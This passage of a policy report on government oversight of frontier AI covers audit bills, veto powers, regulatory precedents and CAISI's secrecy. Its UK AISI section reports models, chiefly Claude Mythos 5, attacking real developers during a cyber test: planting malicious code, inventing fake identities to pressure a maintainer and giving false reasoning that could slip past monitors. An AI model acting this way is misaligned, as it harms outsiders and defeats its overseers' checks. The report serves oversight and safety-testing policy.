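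The blueprint covers internal use more fully. Private assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine unreleased models, security and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. CAISI could give universities and assessment organisations grants to develop the methods. Large developers would also have yearly audits, and Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

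The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that the blueprint leaves out early steps that its listed duties depend on. The evaluations, comparable reports and audits it calls for all require methods that do not exist yet. OpenAI proposes to build CAISI up in stages but sets no date or test for when the office would be ready. The rule on missed deadlines also gives a company a reason to answer CAISI's questions slowly. Congress could fix that by stopping the clock while CAISI waits for an answer.

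OpenAI says that no single company should decide the pace of AI development, yet under its plan each company decides when to release its own model. These positions are consistent if Congress later uses CAISI's findings to write stricter laws, which could take years. In September, a senior OpenAI executive went further than that plan by endorsing the outside reviews in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The version then before Congress included the emergency power to suspend a model.

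Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a company and its models. Companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of certain catastrophes would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

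*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

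Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or define a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Only Congress could make the rules stricter, even though Anthropic itself expects AI to advance very quickly. Hashim does consider the draft better than the July FRONTIER Act on security, escapes from test environments and automated AI research.

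An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft a set of "sensible policies" that the company had promoted since June. After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

After the government's June directive against two of its models, Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge involved. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks the company worried more about enforcement against itself than about weak enforcement against everyone. A right to a quick hearing would protect Anthropic from an arbitrary order without a rule that prevents the government from ever setting a standard.

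### Massachusetts and California

In July the Massachusetts Senate approved a provision that would require developers of the most capable models to hire independent evaluators every four months to look for catastrophic risks, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. These evaluators would examine the models themselves, whereas Illinois requires only a yearly audit of whether the company kept its promises. Testing every four months suits models that companies replace within months, though a company could still train a model and use it internally for ten weeks between evaluations.

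Anthropic supports the proposal, while Google and OpenAI oppose it. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to the legislators in August and asked them to copy Illinois. OpenAI also warned of confusion, according to the headline of Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026). Different tests in different states could force a company to repeat much the same work, but states could reduce the problem by accepting one another's evaluations. Anthropic's position is odd because its federal draft would have overridden the state law it was supporting.

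The provision may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. It is part of a large economic development bill, and the version that the Massachusetts House passed by 148 votes to 2 contained no rules on frontier models. Six negotiators have been trying to reconcile the two chambers' versions since 30 July. The bill will lapse unless both chambers approve a final version by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). In early December, one negotiator said that legislators might not finish all 12 bills under negotiation between the chambers, while another was optimistic.

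California legislators introduced several AI bills on 7 December, the first day of their session. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that legislators also want independent safety auditors stationed inside the companies. This differs from the SAFE AI Act, whose embedded evaluators would work for the government. The California proposal still has to pass both chambers, and the governor could veto it.

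### Civil servants or licensed auditors?

Unlike government evaluators, private auditors usually depend on the company's money, and banning fees tied to the result only partly solves this problem. The auditor gets paid this year whatever the report concludes, but the company can hire someone else next year. If two licensed auditors charge the same, but one usually finds eight out of ten problems and the other finds four, a company that only wants to satisfy the law will choose the second.

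Supporters of private verification, such as Fathom, point out that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier that did poor work. But to know that a verifier is missing problems, the government has to test some of the same models itself, because evidence from an accident may come too late. A licensing system therefore needs a capable government laboratory, though a smaller one than if the government tested everything. Congress could also remove the conflict of interest more directly by having a regulator assign a verifier to each company and pay the fees from a levy on developers, so that no company chose its own verifier.

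Civil servants are less independent in a different way, because they work for politicians. A president could order them to hold up the model of a company he disliked, or try to beat China even if that meant approving a dangerous model. Their independence also depends on which department they work in. All three December bills use Commerce, which also exists to help American companies grow. A 2025 Senate bill would have given evaluations to the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and kept a model off the market until it met the criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Energy has more experience with classified science and less reason to promote AI sales, but it would have to learn much of the rest of the job from scratch.

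The usual case for private auditors on expertise is that they can pay competitive salaries and change their methods quickly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for drawing on the industry's specialists and on competition between them. The Washington Examiner article argues against simply paying CAISI to run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet". That is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker reason to put private bodies in charge, since they do not have the tests either. Competing auditors may also keep a good new method to themselves, while a government laboratory could publish it.

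Trade groups opposed the Illinois law, arguing that it was premature to require audits without certified auditors or agreed methods. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls the argument weak. Audits in Illinois begin only in 2028, and a legal deadline gives people a reason to train as auditors and agree on methods. The deadline could also attract firms that can write reports but know little about AI, so licensing auditors would help.

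Pay is an obstacle for the government, but a fixable one. Ordinary federal salaries stop at about $200,000 a year, and frontier developers often pay researchers several times as much. Placing ten evaluators in each of six companies, at $500,000 per person including overheads, would cost $30 million a year, which Anthropic spends on compute in about half a day. OpenAI's blueprint proposes more flexible hiring rules and temporary postings for experts from industry. Temporary staff would bring current knowledge, but an evaluator who hoped to return to a company would have the same reason to be lenient as an auditor who hoped to keep a client. Banning evaluators from working for a company they examined for a year or two afterwards would help, but it would also deter some good applicants.

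Either government examiners or private auditors could be faster, depending on the circumstances. An evaluator who already works inside a company can start a test the same day, whoever pays the salary. A single government office may have a queue if three companies finish models in the same month, while several private firms can share the work. The US federal shutdown of autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, and a similar one could freeze every release that needed government approval unless the law exempted the examiners. But private auditors are slower when a question involves classified information about weapons, because they may need a security clearance before they can read the results.

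These strengths suggest a division of work. Private testers could do most of the routine testing, for fees that the companies do not control. Government evaluators could set the standard, test for weapons risks and repeat a sample of the private work. *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) describes the senator's October framework of mandatory standards and continuous independent testing, which leaves room for this arrangement. The main disadvantage is that a model could go unchecked if each examiner thought the other had checked it.

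### Should anyone be able to block a release?

OpenAI's blueprint takes the view that examiners should report and recommend, but that neither they nor their superiors should be able to veto a release. The first argument for this view is that the tests are unreliable. If two of 100 models were dangerous, and an examiner caught 90 per cent of dangerous models but also failed 10 per cent of safe ones, the examiner would on average block 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, so more than five in six blocks would be mistakes.

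Whether that is too many depends on how much a mistaken block costs and how much damage a dangerous model would do. If each mistaken block cost $500 million in lost benefits, the total would be $4.9 billion. Blocking would still be worthwhile if each dangerous model it stopped would have done more than about $2.7 billion of damage. These numbers are invented, but they show that blocking can be worthwhile even with a high rate of false alarms. A high rate does make it important to lift mistaken blocks quickly, since a week's delay costs much less than a season's.

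Opponents of a veto also worry about abuse. An official who can stop a product can demand something in return for approving it, and the June directive against Anthropic's models gives companies reason to worry. Without a veto, publicity, liability and lost customers would still put pressure on a company that released a model after a bad report. That pressure would work best for ordinary products, but it would do little about a model the company never planned to sell and would come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

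A veto before release is much easier to justify for open-weight models near the frontier than for models that customers use through a company's own computers. The company can withdraw a model it hosts within hours, so an emergency power to halt it may be enough. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and no order can recall them, so a power that takes effect only after release is useless.

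For hosted models and internal use, a temporary order would address much of Anthropic's concern without requiring the government to win in court first. The Commerce secretary could stop a model at once, so a dangerous one would not keep running while lawyers prepared their case. The secretary would give written reasons and have 14 days to persuade a judge to extend the order, which would limit a bad order to two weeks. The judge would weigh the harm of the delay against the harm the model might do.

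A company must also be able to carry out an order to stop. In July Representative Ted Lieu and Republican colleagues proposed that companies build a "kill switch" and that the Department of Homeland Security be able to order its use in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company ordered to stop Heron would have to find every running copy, including those its staff had started for experiments and those Heron had started itself. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were attacking Hugging Face, so a company might be unable to obey the order until it kept better track of its models.

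## What goes wrong when governments oversee research, and what helps?

An official with the power to stop Heron could still use that power badly or never use it. Overseers in other industries have come to depend on the companies they oversaw, lacked staff who understood the technology, or given in to politicians. A British government laboratory had a different problem in July 2026, when a model it was testing tried to attack people unconnected to the test.

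### Nuclear power

From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. At hearings in 1972, scientists from the commission's own laboratories described doubts about emergency cooling systems. The commission's managers had played these doubts down. Two years later, Congress abolished the commission and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had no duty to promote the industry. Congress gave the NRC a research office to check companies' safety claims with its own experiments. Since the late 1970s, the NRC has also stationed government employees, called resident inspectors, at power plants. They normally stay at any one plant for no more than seven years.

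The research office's findings did not always reach the people who needed them. In 1975 the NRC published a study warning that small leaks and operator errors were more likely to cause a meltdown than the large pipe breaks the agency's rules focused on. Four years later, the Three Mile Island accident began with a small leak that operators misread.

Resident inspectors did not prevent a near miss at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but their managers let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a desire to save the owner money had strongly influenced that decision.

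Critics in the nuclear industry say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is too cautious. The first reactor that the NRC oversaw from application to operation opened in 2023. High building costs and weak demand explain much of the delay, but officials also have a reason to be slow, because they get far more blame for approving a dangerous reactor than for holding up a safe one.

For AI, the research office is probably the better part to copy, because a regulator that can run its own experiments doesn't have to accept a company's account of Heron. Resident inspectors would have a harder job at an AI company than in a nuclear plant, because a reactor stays much the same for decades, while an AI company may replace its model within months. Davis-Besse also suggests that even a good inspector needs a head office willing to act.

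### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking. These employees know the design better than any outsider, and flying became much safer over the decades the FAA worked this way.

When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees with this authority. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's readings, and it made the software much more powerful during development. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers later said they did not.

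Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. After the first, FAA analysts estimated that the fault behind it could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A congressional investigation found that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of problems and not passed them on. In a 2016 company survey of employees in this role, 39 per cent of those who responded reported possible undue pressure. Congress then required the FAA to approve the employees whom manufacturers choose for this work and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

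AI oversight already relies on companies more than the FAA did. The FAA wrote the safety standards that Boeing's employees applied, but California lets AI developers write their own. Air crashes are also obvious, and investigators can usually find the cause, but if Heron put a flaw into its successor's training code, people might not notice for months.

Like Boeing, an AI company could make its product more powerful without the key examiners knowing, for instance by giving Heron new tools. A law could require companies to report such changes before making them, but the regulator would still need enough of its own experts to judge which changes mattered.

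### The Health Effects Institute

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry set up the Health Effects Institute to study the harm from vehicle exhaust, because neither trusted research that the other had paid for. Each normally pays about half of the institute's core budget, but neither chooses the studies. One committee of scientists commissions the research, and another, which had no part in commissioning it, reviews the results. The institute publishes the results whatever they show and does not recommend policy.

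The institute's hardest test came after two large American studies linked fine particles in the air to early death. The EPA relied on them when it tightened its limits in 1997. Industry groups objected that they could not check the data, which included confidential medical records. Both sides accepted the institute as a referee, and it gave the data to a new team of researchers, who reported in 2000 that the original findings largely held up. Carmakers had helped to pay for this review, though many of them did not want that result. Opponents kept fighting the limits, but it became much harder to argue that the original researchers had mishandled the data.

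This is a good template for a jointly funded AI research institute. It is less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model, since the reanalysis took about three years. The institute also needed the original researchers to agree to share their data, and an AI version would need companies to provide access to their models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest putting several years of funding and access to internal models in the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. They would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for the work of defining what counts as safe.

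Outside reviewers of AI companies often work on weaker terms. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact any of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers have to take more on trust than with a study from the Health Effects Institute. The terms were better when METR later agreed to investigate Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic gave METR wide access for eight weeks and let employees share confidential information, though it could still offer less next time.

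### The UK AISI test of July 2026

UK AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it tested seven models on them in 122 runs, asking each model to solve a challenge such as retrieving protected data. To find out what a capable attacker could achieve, the testers gave the models access to the open internet and had the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. They did not tell the models to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction.

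In ten of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the testers' intended route. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, then tried to get harmful code into a public software project run by unrelated developers. It invented several people to vouch for the code and press a maintainer to accept it. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind.

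The maintainer refused the code, and an outside developer who had examined some of it in isolation warned that it was malicious. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. The mistaken instructions do not fully explain what happened, because in some runs a model overstepped even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

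The activity began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour, and UK AISI published its account a week later. UK AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access and, by its own admission, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and searched about 40,000 earlier test records for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests. It then resumed most of the paused tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

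### Two explanations

On 23 October UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the worst run. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) present UK AISI's full analysis in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, with a simulation in place of the internet. They also edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test.

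When asked after about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm real people and was outside the task. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. It often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, while the researchers saw no clearly bad reasons when it concluded that the maintainer was real. They suspect that its training put too much weight on completing tasks, but could not confirm this without knowing how Anthropic had trained it.

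The researchers then ran eight models through 100 other simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 32 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8 per cent for Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 and none for its newer Opus 5.5. The newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

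In August, Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to test AI agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In its October analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic was more critical of the model. The company called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never before seen one of its models try to manipulate real people in this way, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

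When Anthropic ran its own replays from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, but only 13 per cent after researchers edited its earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. In replays that started with the attack under way, the model stopped by itself 2 per cent of the time, or 5 per cent if the record made clear that the developers were real. Both sets of replays suggest that a warning is much more effective before a model has settled on a plan than afterwards.

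The two organisations agree less about monitoring. Anthropic said that the safeguards on Fable 5, its public model, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Järviniemi and colleagues point to an earlier incident inside Anthropic, in which one of its monitors would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

UK AISI accepted that its set-up had contributed and Anthropic accepted that its model had behaved badly, instead of blaming each other. UK AISI is also sharing the records with METR for an independent review, which is good practice, though the institute chose the reviewer and negotiated the scope. The Record notes that this and similar incidents have raised questions about liability and disclosure. A government laboratory should have to report such incidents by the same deadlines as a company and compensate anyone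 its tests harm.

Safer tests can be less informative. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation before its release and found more unsanctioned supply-chain attacks than with earlier OpenAI models (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). But in 89 per cent of runs, the model wrote that the results were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network. For most tests, the added safety is worth the less certain results. When a question can only be answered on the open internet, someone outside the testing team should approve the access, and staff should watch the run live.

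### CAISI's resources

CAISI, the US testing office, has an operating budget of $15 million, according to IFP. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) calls the office "tiny" and says it has no permanent leader. At $300,000 a person including overheads, its budget would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for compute. UK AISI has roughly five times as much money. The NRC employed about 2,800 people in 2024 and oversaw 94 working reactors, along with other uses of radioactive material.

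CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by June 2026, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). Five developers have agreed to let the office test their models before release. If each finished six models a year, CAISI's entire budget would cover at most $500,000 of testing per model, about the price of the least thorough of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of audit. The same budget also has to pay for writing guidance and assessing Chinese models, including several that NIST lists for 2026.

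In June, Representative Obernolte proposed raising the office's funding to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody could say exactly what the office would need, FedScoop reported. More money would not solve the whole problem. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says federal hiring rules, which were meant to prevent favouritism, now mostly cause delay. It adds that agencies hesitate to hire because employees are hard to dismiss. Weaker job protections might speed up hiring, but they would also make it easier to punish an evaluator for an unwelcome result.

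An office this small has to borrow expertise from the industry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a chemistry-risk test that Scale AI produced with CAISI. Scale sells training data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49 per cent of it in 2025. There is no sign that the test favours anyone, but an office that cannot build its own tests would struggle to spot a biased one.

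Better-funded examiners also struggle to keep up. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have already beaten the hardest simulated network UK AISI had built.

### Political control

Control of CAISI has moved towards the White House. In the spring, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI. By October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

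The White House has a reasonable argument for closer coordination, since a model that can attack computer networks concerns several departments. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a test result for political reasons. But when staff report informally, outsiders are unlikely to find out who asked for a change.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, wrote to both White House officials in June to express concern about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

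### The case against discretion

Critics of government review worry most that informal pressure will turn voluntary review into a licensing requirement with no published rules or right of appeal. In September the White House had still not released its August testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The treatment of Anthropic's models this year supports this worry. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access to its models, while other officials competed for influence over AI policy. A start-up in the same position might not have had such powerful support.

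Intelligence agencies bring a further conflict of interest. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the June order covers. The agency knows a lot about cyberattacks, but it also uses software flaws for spying, so it may see a model that finds them as an asset. It kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for its own use for more than five years, and warned Microsoft only after somebody had stolen its method of attack. In 2017 criminals used that method to disrupt British hospitals. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, has reason to be wary of the NSA. In 2014 it withdrew a method of generating random numbers after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had built a secret weakness into it.

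Nguyen and colleagues, one of whom was the NSA's chief AI officer, warn that an oversight body could turn into "a bespoke, intelligence-community subsidiary". They propose that a small group with security clearance advise on threats but not write the tests. They would also decide in advance which kinds of findings go to the public, which go only to the developer and which stay classified.

These are strong arguments against informal power, but they don't show that Congress should leave oversight alone, since a law could limit that power.

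### Which safeguards work?

**Fixed terms** protect officials only if courts enforce them. The NRC's five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and the law allows the president to remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. President Trump dismissed one in June 2025 without giving such a reason. That year the Supreme Court let him remove members of several other agencies with similar protection while their cases continued. A fixed term still makes a dismissal conspicuous, and an acting director of CAISI lacks even that protection. A House committee has approved a bill to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not by itself stop a commerce secretary from directing its work.

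**Fee funding** works better if companies cannot negotiate over it. Credit-rating agencies took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated, and their generous ratings helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. The NRC also gets most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but they must pay by law and can't choose another regulator. Conditions attached to fees can also do harm. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees in return for faster reviews with target dates. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before those dates were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though the FDA disputed some of the data. An AI fee should therefore depend on a developer's revenue or compute and carry no promise of a quick decision.

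**Published criteria** take little effort to produce and would answer many of the critics' objections. A regulator can keep its test questions secret and still publish what a model must achieve and how officials will count the results. In Heron's case, a published rule on how to count runs in which the model recognises a test would have settled, before anyone knew the outcome, whether 6 or 15 per cent was the right figure.

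A right of appeal protects companies from harsh decisions but doesn't correct lenient ones. The owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, for example, had no reason to challenge the extra weeks the NRC gave it. An AI regulator should let its staff file formal dissents, as the NRC does, and should have an inspector general who can investigate when managers overrule an examiner.

**Rotation** limits friendships between evaluators and company staff, but it also loses knowledge. An evaluator who needs six months to understand a developer's systems and leaves after a year is fully useful for only half the posting. Overlapping postings of two or three years would be more sensible. Rotation does not stop an evaluator from hoping for a job at the company, so the waiting period discussed earlier is still needed.

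**Separating research from enforcement** encourages people to be open. Since 1976, American pilots have sent confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA because they feared the FAA would punish them. AI developers might likewise tell a research laboratory things they would hide from an enforcer. But enforcers may ignore what the researchers find, as the NRC did before Three Mile Island even though it housed both offices. American transport law addresses this problem by requiring the Transportation Department to reply within 90 days to safety recommendations from independent accident investigators and explain any refusal. Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator could reject its researchers' advice but would have to give reasons.

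## What do governments keep secret about frontier AI, and why?

Requiring officials to explain their decisions does little for the public if they explain them only to each other. Governments may hold four kinds of unpublished information about frontier AI: the results of tests on companies' models, the thresholds officials use to choose which models to review, the incidents companies report, and the capabilities a government has built or bought for itself. What they publish varies widely.

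| | US federal government | Britain | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | A few reports from more than 40 evaluations | Many reports, but UK AISI chooses which | The AI Office has no duty to publish its own | The state does not test models |
| Thresholds | Classified for cyber capability | None in law | Public | Public |
| Reported incidents | No public reporting process | A detailed account of an incident in UK AISI's own tests | Confidential | A yearly summary without names, starting in 2027 |
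| Its own capabilities | The value of some contracts, but little about use | Very little | A matter for member states | – |

### Rules that companies could read but not copy

Officials use classified benchmarks to decide which models qualify for the voluntary cyber review. The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The maker of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, would therefore have to ask the government whether Heron qualified. The White House order of June 2026 lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

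The order did not classify the rest of the framework, which includes how the government protects a model it borrows and who else gets early access. Officials finished the framework by their August deadline but did not publish it. One official told Axios that leaving things unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor reported that they had not seen details of the framework before officials briefed companies on 4 August. Officials showed the document at the briefing but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. One source described the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean".

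Several details leaked within days. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* describes a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework excludes models whose weights anyone can download, and it does not clearly define the capability and risk conditions. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit employees' access. Officials from several offices would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

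Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, interprets the limit on employees' access as applying to the developer's own staff. If so, the review would restrict internal deployment for up to 30 days, which few other American rules do. But a company could have used a nearly finished model internally for months before submitting it. Outsiders would need to read the text to tell how much the restriction achieves.

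These details would be of little use to an attacker. The full text may contain something more sensitive, but officials could remove that and publish the rest.

### Who objected

People who disagree about most AI regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expected a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything the previous administration had planned. Representative Lori Trahan wanted frontier AI overseen by a civilian agency whose work people could see and question. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a left-right coalition later asked the White House to publish the framework.

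Smaller companies that officials did not brief complained that they have to decide whether to submit a model under rules they have not read. Developers of open-weight models, whom officials largely left out of the preview, also worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

Allied governments were also unsure what access they would have. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner with early access. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear in October whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a ban would hurt UK AISI badly, because much of its most useful work depends on seeing American models before release.

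### Sixty pages, all withheld

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). This law lets anyone ask for federal records but has nine exemptions. The group also asked who the trusted partners were and what legal authority the government was using. It sued four federal bodies on 1 September.

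Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) describes "a secret de facto regulatory regime" in which Congress cannot oversee the rules and companies cannot find out why officials excluded them. The group did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It also argued that secrecy holds back safety work. OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face break-in within about six weeks, but researchers working on the problem could not know whether the government's review tested for it.

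The government sent 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October officials told Protect Democracy that they had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list they supplied:

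- the seven-page framework, dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security from May, which officials identified as the record of their legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI developers, totalling 46 pages, that named trusted partners.

Officials have a reasonable case for withholding the partners' names. They took the names from developers' confidential customer lists, and publishing them could help an attacker who wanted a powerful unreleased model find the organisations that had it.

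Officials' case for withholding the framework looks weaker. They relied partly on an exemption for classified information, although in August an official had described the framework as unclassified. That official may have misspoken, or someone may have classified the document later, which the rules allow within limits even after a FOIA request. Officials also used an exemption for internal advice, but courts have generally not let agencies use it to hide rules they have adopted and apply, and several companies had already read this document. For a third exemption, officials relied on a 2015 law that mainly protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments.

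### More than 40 evaluations, few reports

Some of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations covered models that were still unreleased, according to NIST. CAISI's agreements with developers also cover tests after release. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that developers supply versions with weaker safeguards and that testing can take place in classified settings.

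Only a small fraction of this work seems to have led to public reports. In late 2024 CAISI's predecessor and UK AISI published joint tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, and in 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Some of the 40 may be brief tests that would not justify a report. But without a list, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found nothing alarming in the unpublished work or kept alarming results private.

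In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the new order into effect, according to unnamed sources in a *Wall Street Journal* story relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd objected to the pause and argued that publication would help American companies that build models and tests (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

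CAISI published again within weeks, releasing a joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on 23 July. The assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), compares how often Kimi K3 and other models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Either the pause had ended or it did not cover this work.

CAISI doesn't have to promise a developer confidentiality to test a model that anyone can download, which could innocently explain why it publishes more about Chinese models. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business and has more to lose from an unflattering report on an American model, and that motive would produce the same publication record.

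### Britain, Europe and the states

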